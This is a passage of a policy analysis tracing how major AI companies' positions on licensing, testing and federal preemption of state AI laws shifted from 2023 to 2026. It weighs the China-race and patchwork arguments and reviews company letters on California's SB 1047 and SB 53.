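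Google and Microsoft mostly agreed on how to regulate applications of AI. Smith's blueprint quoted with approval a Google white paper from the previous week, which recommended that governments have industry regulators update their rules for AI. The two companies disagreed mainly about whether the most capable models needed their own regulator.

Google opposed a single AI department in 2023, but it did not oppose licensing. Walker, its senior policy executive, told the Washington Post that licensing large models was worth exploring but that the government should take a broader approach involving every sector and agency, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023). Because he was open to licensing but did not ask for it, his position was much weaker than Microsoft's endorsement and left Google with less to retract later.

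Google also raised the main themes of 2025 fairly early. At a panel some time after President Biden's AI executive order of October 2023, Walker said that American rules should enable the industry, especially as China was investing in large language models, and should avoid a fragmented system of state laws. According to The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’*, he added that creating a new AI agency mattered less than getting every existing agency to understand AI in its own field. In 2026, however, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a body for the most capable models that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee.

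### Anthropic's tests and registry

In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) to the NTIA, Anthropic asked for several binding duties but did not include licensing in its opening summary of recommendations. It proposed that developers confidentially register large training runs with their national government before starting them, and report the type of model, the computing equipment, the expected completion date and their safety plans.

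Anthropic also wanted the government to require external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, before a developer could release an advanced system. Because private AI laboratories employed most of the people able to do this work, Anthropic said the government should first make sure that good outside testers were available.

Its third proposal came closest to prior approval. Researchers would develop tests for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or acting autonomously, and use them to set a risk threshold. The law could then require developers to test every model against it:

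- If a model fell below the threshold, the developer could deploy it after showing that it met existing safety standards.
- If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators, who would review it immediately.

Anthropic wrote that suitable safeguards should be determined "before allowing deployment", but did not specify who would give permission. Amodei did not specify this in his Senate testimony the following month either. Even if regulators made the decision, the rule would be narrower than requiring a licence for every advanced developer, though it could be equally strict for the models that Anthropic worried about most.

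The comment also contains early versions of two arguments that became common in 2025. Anthropic warned that a "patchwork of competing certifications" would hinder progress, but it was talking about different countries' rules, and it recommended international standards. It also feared that careless disclosure of confidential information could speed up a race with "adversarial states". It still wanted the audits, but proposed limiting what auditors saw and requiring them to protect it.

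### OpenAI's bargain of March 2025

OpenAI submitted its proposals for the Action Plan on 13 March 2025. Christopher Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, signed the document, and Lehane (2025) put the proposals on regulation under the heading "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate". He offered the federal government access to AI companies' knowledge and models, and in return he wanted relief from state laws. The arrangement would work as follows:

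1. The Commerce Department would run a single office through which companies dealt with the government's national security and economic experts. It might do so by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, the body that the Biden administration had set up to test advanced models.
2. Companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". They would keep the government informed about their models' abilities and risks, and could test them at secure federal sites.
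3. The government would help to develop technical standards for evaluating the most capable models and protecting them from security threats. It would also examine foreign models for hidden access or malign influence.
4. Participating companies would receive tools and classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection for the information they shared.
5. They would also receive protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example.

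According to a footnote, the fifth step would require an act of Congress. Without one, the White House could set up the office and start testing models, but it could not give companies the relief from state law that made the exchange worthwhile.

Under the 2025 proposal, a state would lose the power to enforce its law, while a company could apparently stop cooperating whenever it liked. Lehane did not say whether a company that left the scheme, or kept its most worrying model out of it, would lose its protection from state rules. Under OpenAI's 2023 proposal, a developer that failed to meet the conditions might not have been allowed to create its next model. In 2025, the government's main leverage would have been to withhold contracts, intelligence and legal protection.

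It is also unclear how many state laws OpenAI wanted to override. Lehane first offered companies relief from 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. These were proposals rather than laws, and they were not limited to the safety of advanced models. The later request for preemption covered only rules on frontier model security, a much smaller group. His one example was a bill that Newsom had vetoed about six months earlier. The narrower wording is more likely to reflect what OpenAI wanted in a statute because it accompanies the specific terms of the exchange, but the larger number made the problem look more urgent.

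Lehane justified the exchange by citing competition with China. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. He took the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", though he conceded that R1 was at best on a par with several American models.

He then listed state AI laws among China's strategic advantages. He argued that states could enforce these laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they would burden only the American side. He added that the laws might reduce the quality of the training data available to American developers. On copyright, he similarly claimed that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any material and American ones could not. Neither of OpenAI's 2023 written proposals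 on regulation had mentioned China.

In a summary published the same day, OpenAI (2025) said the proposals built on an "Economic Blueprint" it had released in January. OpenAI (2025) was still using the argument about China in October 2025, when it told the same White House office that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. It warned that a shortage of electricity threatened the American advantage in AI.

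The March submission does not mention licensing AI developers. This does not show that OpenAI opposed licensing, and the evidence that it had turned against prior approval comes from Altman's testimony two months later. Still, the omission is significant because Lehane discussed the national security risks of the most capable models at some length. OpenAI had proposed licences in 2023 for models that might endanger public safety, but in 2025 it proposed voluntary testing for a similar set of dangers.

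### The other submissions of March 2025

Google also asked for a new federal policy framework to supersede existing state-level rules, according to eWeek's *Google to White House*. Its other requests included faster permits for energy projects, incentives for utilities to make better use of their existing equipment, and more federal money for early-stage research, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Google said that the right policies would secure America's position as an "AI powerhouse".

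Walker explained the reason more bluntly in an interview the following month. He had once thought the United States was a couple of years ahead of China, but now thought the lead was a few months, according to Washington AI Network's *Google's Kent Walker Calls for Unified Standards on AI* (2025). His concern about state laws was not new, and preemption is compatible with the hub-and-spoke plan, in which federal regulators would oversee AI in their own industries. Google had moved from wanting to avoid fragmented state laws to asking the federal government to override them, a smaller change than OpenAI's.

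Microsoft had not published its full submission by 17 March, when Fortune (2025) compared the companies' proposals. Smith had instead written a blog post about the diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that limited exports of advanced AI chips by sorting countries into three tiers. He wanted more countries in the top tier, which had the easiest access, and more resources for the Commerce Department to enforce the requirement that exported chips go only to data centres certified as secure by the US government. This enforcement would stop Chinese companies from renting powerful chips through small operators in Asia and the Middle East. Because the post was about chip exports, it does not show whether Microsoft still supported licences for American developers.

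Anthropic's submission of 6 March focused on national security. The company urged the government to build up its own ability to test American and foreign models, tighten controls on chip exports, and add 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. State law was not a main topic of the submission. Anthropic had also cared about testing in 2023, but had then emphasized what developers should have to do before releasing a model. Meta mainly wanted to keep openly available models free of restrictions, and it also cited competition with China.

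AI firms continued to support export controls, as they did at the Senate hearing two months later. OpenAI even proposed barring China and its close allies from American AI systems.

### What each company put in writing

The table covers the four companies whose 2023 proposals appear above. "Silent" means the company did not raise the subject in the document. A dash means published accounts of the document do not settle the point, so it is not evidence of silence or opposition. Microsoft's 2023 entry refers to the legal half of its blueprint, and its 2025 entry refers to Smith's post on chip exports.

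| Company and year | Licensing | Audits or testing | Preemption | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Supported for future, highly capable models | Risk assessments as a possible licence condition; outside audits left open in the NTIA comment | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Silent on licensing developers | Voluntary testing with the federal government | Requested | Main reason for the proposals |
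| Microsoft, 2023 | Supported for models and data centres | Internal and external tests before release | Silent | Silent |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Certification of foreign data centres that receive advanced chips | – | – | Reason for stricter enforcement of export rules |
| Google, 2023 | Not requested; Walker called it worth exploring | Audits and assessments in proportion to risk | – | – |
| Google, 2025 | – | – | Requested | Raised by Walker in an interview in April |
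| Anthropic, 2023 | Not among its listed recommendations | Compulsory outside testing before release | Not among its listed recommendations | Not named there |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Not among its main topics | More government capacity to test models | Not among its main topics | Reason for tighter chip controls |

### How far consultation comments can be trusted

A consultation comment is good evidence of what a company was willing to request under its own name on a given date, but weaker evidence of its priorities, because the government chooses the subject. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked what measures would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems were legal, safe and trustworthy. A company could answer that fully without mentioning state laws or China. In 2025, Lehane was replying to an administration that had made dominance its goal, and he quoted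 Trump's order at the top of the first page.

The difference in questions does not fully explain the change between the 2023 and 2025 proposals. In 2023, the NTIA asked whether accountability rules might harm "the competitiveness of U.S. developers", a question Anthropic reproduced in its reply. OpenAI could have used this question to warn about China but did not. Companies could also have used the Action Plan consultation to propose a licence for models that threatened national security. These omissions deserve more weight than the absence of preemption from the 2023 comments, because Congress had not passed a general AI law that could have replaced state rules, and the states had not yet passed the laws now in dispute.

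OpenAI and Microsoft also risked little by supporting a licensing system in their comments to the NTIA, because the agency could not create one. It received about 1,447 comments and planned to use them in a report (NTIA, 2023). Neither consultation required a company to accept or reject a bill with definite thresholds, deadlines and penalties.

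## The arguments from China and from a patchwork of state laws

Companies that asked the federal government in 2025 to override state AI laws relied on two logically independent arguments, often in the same document. One was about competition with China, and the other was about the cost of obeying many different state laws.

### What each argument assumes

The China argument, much as OpenAI made it in March 2025, goes like this:

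1. The United States leads China in AI by only a small margin.
2. State rules slow American developers.
3. Chinese developers carry no comparable burden.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the state rules prevent.
5. Congress should therefore override the state rules.

The patchwork argument is more ordinary, and other industries have used it for decades:

1. States pass AI laws that differ from one another.
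2. A company that sells one product nationwide has to satisfy all of them, so each new law adds to its costs.
3. Small companies have less revenue to cover those costs, so they suffer most.
4. One federal rule would cost less and protect the public about as well.
5. Congress should therefore replace the state laws with a federal one.

The China argument favours lighter rules, whether state or federal. If an outside audit delays a model by two weeks, the effect on the race with China is the same whichever government ordered it. The patchwork argument supports a single national set of rules, however strict. It is compatible with the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023, provided the states didn't add their own rules. It takes both arguments to support the position Altman took in May 2025, which was one federal framework with a light touch.

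### How large the lead is

In the most useful critique of the China argument, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that there is a race and examines the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. The article is a legal argument based on other people's data. Abiri asks whether deregulation produces a lasting lead, whether it speeds up innovation, and whether faster innovation makes a country safer.

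Abiri's main evidence about the American lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That supports the companies' premise that the lead was small, but it weakens their case for suspending state laws. If a competitor can close most of a gap in about a year, a few months' lead gained by suspending those laws will not last. A company could reply that even a short lead matters if the leader uses it to build something decisive, such as AI that greatly accelerates AI research. But anyone who believes that also has a strong reason to want such a system tested before its developer uses it.

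The percentages are an imperfect measure of the American lead because they compare test scores rather than time, and a gap in scores shrinks as the best models approach full marks, whether or not the others have caught up. Abiri's figures also stop in early 2025. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind those released by the leading American firms, which also had stronger unreleased models. The lead was still short, but it had lasted through almost a year with California's SB 53 in force.

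Other critics doubt that there is a race with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one who calls the contest for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, often by people who profit from it. On this view, the real race is among American companies. The same paper cites a one-trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China, which suggests that China is competing. The critic's claim that people profit from promoting the race is therefore easier to accept than the claim that the race is largely a fiction.

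### Whether state rules slow American developers

Of the three state laws on frontier models, only California's SB 53 was in force in December 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and so does Illinois's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Any delay these laws have caused so far must therefore come from SB 53 or from preparing for the other two.

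SB 53 requires every frontier developer, including those too small for its stricter duties, to publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use and risk assessment results. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to life (Regulatory Oversight, *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements*, 2025). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

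A developer does not have to wait for an official's answer under any of these provisions, so complying mostly takes staff time. The amount is hard to estimate. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, says AI laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author instead asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and estimate the hours of work required by California's privacy regulations and a federal reporting rule, neither of which is a frontier safety law.

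Broader figures are even less relevant. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites research that associates a 10% increase in a state's regulatory restrictions with a 0.37% drop in GDP. The research covered regulation in general, so it can't be used to estimate what a safety report costs OpenAI.

Abiri overstates the opposite case. He argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. But one of the reviews he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding is a good reason to doubt the companies' premise that regulation slows innovation, but it gives little support to Abiri's claim that regulation often speeds it up.

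*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, noted that AI had made "striking advances in areas ranging from mathematics to coding" in the year after California passed SB 53. Nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without the law, but a company that says it is making America lose the AI race should be able to name a model the law delayed.

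The companies' own filings may not help much. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to federal policymakers, found that business commenters cited less evidence of every type and relied mostly on websites. The research they did cite was most often their own. This leaves their claims about costs poorly supported, though not necessarily false.

### Whether Chinese developers go unregulated

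China also regulates AI developers, in one respect more heavily than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the public in China have had to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with regulators if the services can influence public opinion. In practice, companies have needed official clearance before releasing a chatbot to the public, which is close to the prior approval that Altman called disastrous. The services' output must also uphold "core socialist values".

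Even commentators who want preemption concede part of this. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, says Beijing's approach "is hardly a model of light-touch regulation". The article argues that China's advantage is having one set of rules nationwide. This is the patchwork argument with China as the example, and it no longer relies on the premise that Chinese companies are free of burdens.

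A narrower version of the premise, that Chinese rules may do little to slow frontier research, is more plausible. The rules deal largely with public services and political content, and they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China. OpenAI also argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. That is probably true of a Chinese developer with no American office whose models anyone can download. But a federal law would be just as hard to enforce against such a developer, so this is a weak reason to prefer federal rules to state ones.

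### One race, several policies

The companies' opponents, and sometimes the companies themselves, have used the same rivalry to justify quite different policies. Each policy needs a further assumption that the size of the American lead cannot supply:

| Policy | Who has drawn it from the race | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Override state laws | OpenAI, March 2025 | State laws cause serious delay, and their federal replacement would cause less |
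| Restrict chip exports | Anthropic, March 2025 | China cannot soon make or buy equivalent chips |
| Expand federal testing of models | Anthropic, March 2025 | Tests find real dangers without costing much time |
| Regulate more strictly | Abiri | Capabilities spread quickly, so an unsafe American model soon endangers Americans too |

Export controls are the clearest case in which the race with China is used to justify more government intervention. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes the strict American policy on selling chips to China, which it says is now loosening, as an attempt to gain security through AI dominance. Exporters lose sales under such a policy, so anyone who supports it accepts that national security can justify burdens on American firms. Supporters therefore can't reject a state law just because it burdens firms, and have to weigh that burden against what the law prevents.

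References to the AI race in a single speech can support arguments both for and against regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Abiri quotes both remarks. If theft is the danger, the government has a reason to regulate American laboratories by requiring better security.

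### What was new in 2025

Senators and executives were already talking about China in 2023. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings on AI oversight that the Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages from the hearings into themes and identified three understandings that industry witnesses often invoked and senators took up: that AI promises tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance the country's values and interests by building it, which Leach calls "AI nationalism".

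Some examples of AI nationalism are about China. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy. Nvidia's Dally said the government should balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran a company called Deep Media, warned senators not to adopt China's regulations, which he thought went too far. By 2025, OpenAI was presenting China as a competitor that would benefit from American regulation.

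Leach's study shows that the theme was present but not how common it was, because it gives representative examples instead of counts. The category is also very broad. It includes Altman's request that new laws spare small companies and open-source projects, which he made while asking the Senate to license large companies. Leach was looking for industry influence, and a researcher with another purpose might have put that remark in a different category.

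In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles for 27 ways in which companies can bend regulation to their own interests, and found 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Three-quarters of the articles were Reuters stories from around the international AI summits and the negotiation of the European AI Act, between late 2023 and early 2025. The rest came from a collection of articles that researchers had selected for their coverage of this kind of influence. Pairs of coders initially chose exactly the same labels for only 21 articles and had no label in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The study is decent evidence that companies often appeal to the national interest in their arguments, but it cannot show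 whether this became more common.

The Biden administration, like the Trump administration, feared losing to China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an account of private conversations with senior Biden officials in which every discussion "came back to China".

In 2025 companies used that fear to ask for something different. Altman had mentioned the danger in 2023 and still wanted a new agency, but by March 2025 OpenAI was citing it to ask for relief from state rules. State legislatures had begun to pass bills that companies wanted overridden. More importantly, the federal government had changed its position, so an argument for lighter rules was now the most likely to succeed. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes "a total reversal in the US federal stance".

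### Safety as a reason to wait

Companies have also used the language of safety to argue against binding rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) traces the use of the word "nascent". In its 2023 comment to the NTIA, OpenAI called the science of AI risk evaluation nascent and urged the government to help it mature. In Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, Amodei used the same idea as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

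Yew and Judge argue that companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but describe the science as too immature for law. In their account, more research then strengthens the case for the voluntary promises, while legislation can always be put off until the next round of research. Yew and Judge compare this loop to backburning, in which firefighters set a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

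The paper is a conceptual analysis of selected statements and does not argue that the safety techniques are ineffective. The OpenAI example is also less damaging in context, since the same comment supported licensing for future models. Immature tests may be a good reason to avoid writing detailed ones into a statute, but they are a poor reason to refuse disclosure, which is how regulators would learn whether the tests work. SB 53 roughly follows this logic. As Ziosi and her co-authors describe it, the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives officials ways to check.

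### Who pays for differing laws

The R Street Institute's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states* counts more than 1,200 state AI proposals in 2025, of which more than 180 passed. These laws cover many subjects, and few of them concern the safety of frontier models.

The claim about small companies does not describe the frontier laws well. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says it applies to "only a handful of actors". New York's law originally set a $100 million minimum for computing costs and covered distilled models, which developers train on the output of other models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language.

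Brookings reports a concern that companies will keep their models or revenue just below regulatory thresholds. A threshold based on computing power will also catch more developers as chips become cheaper. These are reasons to revise the thresholds, and a federal law with the same thresholds would have the same problems.

The frontier laws differ, for example on reporting deadlines and outside audits, but a company can often meet several such rules by following the strictest. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's ordinary deadline, and one audit for Illinois is enough because California and New York don't require any. The extra expense comes from separate forms, offices and definitions, and is much smaller than the phrase "fifty different sets of rules" suggests.

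Small companies have more reason to complain about laws on the use of AI. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, for example, imposes duties on developers and on businesses that use AI for important decisions. Some evidence suggests that such rules burden small firms more than large ones. One study of Europe's privacy law, which applies to companies of nearly every size, found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones.

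The FRONTIER Act would therefore do little for start-ups, the companies that the patchwork argument is supposed to protect. It would override state laws on frontier models, which mostly don't apply to start-ups, and leave in place state laws on uses of AI, which often cover them.

### The constitutional argument

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. The paper presents the most developed legal version of the patchwork argument and cites the study of Europe's privacy law. It argues that some state AI laws may already be unconstitutional, whatever Congress does.

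The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits the states, even when Congress has not acted. This limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, forbids states from discriminating against outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, it also forbids burdens on interstate commerce that are "clearly excessive" compared with a law's local benefits. Some courts still enforce a separate ban on states regulating business that takes place wholly in other states. The year-old argument about AI depends mainly on *Pike*'s comparison of burdens and benefits.

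The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. Farmers elsewhere faced higher costs, but they could choose how to respond. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack the same choices:

- A farmer could stop selling in California. The developer of an open model cannot stop people in New York from downloading and using it.
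- A farmer could raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest as before. A developer cannot publish a safety assessment of only the part of a model that New Yorkers use.
- A farmer could raise prices. Many AI products are free, so there is no price to raise.

They concede that a judge might dismiss the last point, because *Ross* does not protect a company's preferred way of doing business. They also question the benefits of the state laws, since a malicious developer could complete the required paperwork and still release something harmful. They want states to punish harmful uses, such as fraud and discrimination, and leave the regulation of model development to Congress. In 2023, IBM's Montgomery had asked for a similar focus on uses.

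*Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, which the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote for a start-up lobby group, set out the doctrine on 2 December 2025. Nine days later, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, partly under that doctrine.

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* gives the fullest reply to the patchwork argument. States lost early internet cases because website operators could not tell where their readers were, so one state's law governed everyone. Companies can now locate users and change what they see. The Supreme Court recognized this in 2025 when it upheld a Texas age-check law for pornography sites, although that was a free speech case. The essay concludes that differences among state laws are a normal feature of federalism,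 and that a challenger must prove that each law it contests imposes an excessive burden.

Location technology is only a partial answer to the argument. OpenAI can show Californians a different version of ChatGPT, but a developer cannot confine a downloadable file to particular states, and no company will train a separate frontier model for each state. The state laws avoid most of this difficulty because they mainly require documents and reports. Perault and Ramaswamy would have a much stronger case if a state dictated how developers train their models or blocked a release.

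Several of their allies think the courts are unlikely to help. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes regulatory patchworks, reads *Ross* as a significant retreat by judges from policing state laws. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a different constitutional test, partly because *Ross* narrowed the existing one. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) say in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. A company challenging a law has to show that the law's burden is clearly excessive, so missing data will usually help the state.

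The best argument for a single national rule is more about democracy than cost. Brookings notes that SB 53 works as a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California. The law therefore affects people in Ohio, who cannot vote for California's legislators. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that this violates the equality of the states, since the size of a state's economy should not determine its power over other Americans. This objection would hold even if California's law were sensible and cheap to comply with. Defenders of the state laws can answer that California is regulating companies that do business there, and that Congress can change the outcome at any time.

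Congress clearly has the power to override state AI laws, as Farlow points out in *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*, but the Senate declined to use it for the moratorium. Congress has set national rules for other industries, and *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* cites telecommunications, the internet and aviation as precedents for doing the same with AI. Aviation is an awkward precedent for anyone who also wants light regulation, because airlines still need federal permission to operate.

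## Letters and endorsements on state safety bills, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 onwards, AI companies had to decide whether they could accept specific state bills. A company that writes to California legislators usually states its position at the top of the letter, such as "support", "oppose" or "support if amended". The letters also list the changes a company wants, so anyone can compare its requests with the law that passed.

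### SB 1047: Anthropic's conditions

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter about SB 1047 to the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, wrote that Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood. It would support the bill if legislators made all its changes, and might or might not if they made only some. His version would have worked like this:

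1. A company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to publish a safety plan. The state would not decide what went into the plan.
2. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
3. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A bad plan could make the developer liable even if somebody else had misused the model.

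Dempsey defended the third step by arguing that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

He also wanted legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and a rule requiring cloud companies to identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power. His changes would have narrowed whistleblower protections and given companies 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report an incident.

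In 2023 Anthropic wanted compulsory outside testing before release, but by July 2024 it wanted the state to let developers decide what their safety plans contained. Dempsey argued that the science was young and officials might order the wrong measures. That would be just as true of federal officials, so Anthropic's preference for federal law does not explain the change. His alternative, which relies on damages, is also weaker when the harm is catastrophic, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

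Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic had proposed, and on 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. Legislators had removed the agency but kept the customer checks and the short reporting deadline. Amodei also worried about how the state would supervise private auditors, and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. He did not explicitly ask Newsom to sign the bill.

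Amodei's remark about not legislating "too prescriptively, too early" comes from this letter. Yew and Judge cite the remark as an example of companies using immature science to put off regulation. It is a poor example, because Amodei made it while listing the bill's benefits and added that the immaturity of the science was also a reason to push companies to invest in the science. Dempsey's July letter fits their argument better.

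### SB 1047: OpenAI's case for federal action

OpenAI (2024) sent its letter, marked "oppose", on the same day as Amodei's. In it, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that national security and American competitiveness required federal regulation of frontier models. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical and biological threats, and that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken everyone's efforts. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

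Kwon did not rule out state laws on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Consistent with this distinction, OpenAI backed a California bill at the time on labelling AI-generated content, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*.

Senator Scott Wiener responded within hours in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of his bill. This was nearly right, though Kwon had objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans. Kwon also said he supported the aim of developing frontier models safely.

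The federal bills Kwon named don't show that OpenAI would have welcomed similar duties from Congress, as it should have if his only objection was to state enforcement. OpenAI had endorsed one bill to put the US AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, one to widen access to research resources and one to train more people in AI. As Kwon described them, none would have required anything of a developer. He did not mention Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework, which was almost a year old, or the licences that OpenAI had supported in 2023.

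Two former OpenAI researchers publicly criticized the company's opposition, as DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

In his August 2024 letter, Kwon was already citing both competition with China and the danger of a patchwork of state laws to oppose a state safety bill. Joe Biden was president, and the election was more than two months away. Trump's return to office therefore cannot explain why OpenAI adopted these arguments, but it may explain why the company moved from opposing one bill to requesting federal preemption in March 2025.

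### SB 1047: the other developers

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Wiener a five-page letter. In it, he complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic duties for open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

Google also wrote a letter about the bill. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes it as warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, though a Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta. Both companies opposed the bill, and The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* lists them, along with OpenAI, among the companies that lobbied against it.

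Microsoft's position is less clear. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) mentions a lengthy Microsoft letter in a passage about vocal opposition from the technology giants, which suggests that the company had at least some objections. It would be useful to know whether it objected to the rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, because Smith had proposed much the same rule in 2023.

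Trade associations opposed the bill even after the amendments. In a coalition letter of 23 August, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), they complained of "untenable liability risks" and said the changes had left most of the bill's main problems in place. Two days earlier, Amodei had called the amended bill substantially improved.

Elon Musk supported SB 1047, as ITPro reported. His endorsement as xAI's founder is weaker evidence of the company's position than a company letter listing acceptable and unacceptable clauses would have been.

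### SB 53: a request that did not name the bill

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener introduced SB 53. On 11 August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom, who would decide whether to sign the bill. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not mention SB 53 by name. In it, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a comparable framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

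OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code. It had also agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, on testing its models, so under Lehane's proposal it could have complied with California's law almost immediately.

Lehane's proposal would have let the largest developers satisfy California's law by signing the European code or a federal testing agreement. He had a reasonable point about duplication, because the European code covers much of the same ground as SB 53. But signing the code is voluntary, and California could not have enforced it. A federal testing agreement would not necessarily have required companies to publish anything, and publication was central to SB 53.

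The Senate had struck out the federal moratorium about six weeks earlier. With no federal override likely soon, OpenAI was asking California to give way voluntarily. Lehane repeated the company's argument about China and asked readers to imagine the Space Race with California's aerospace industry held back by regulation. The next day, OpenAI (2025) published a note that again warned about a patchwork of state laws.

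Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, saying the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. In a later post, Anthropic gave a better reason for turning voluntary practices into law, arguing that companies could then no longer quietly abandon them as competition grew. It still wanted a federal standard.

SB 53 closely resembles what Dempsey requested in 2024, including the 15-day reporting deadline and the absence of a new agency for frontier models. The main omission is his proposal on liability. Legislators had moved most of the way toward Anthropic's position, so the company could endorse the bill without changing its own views much.

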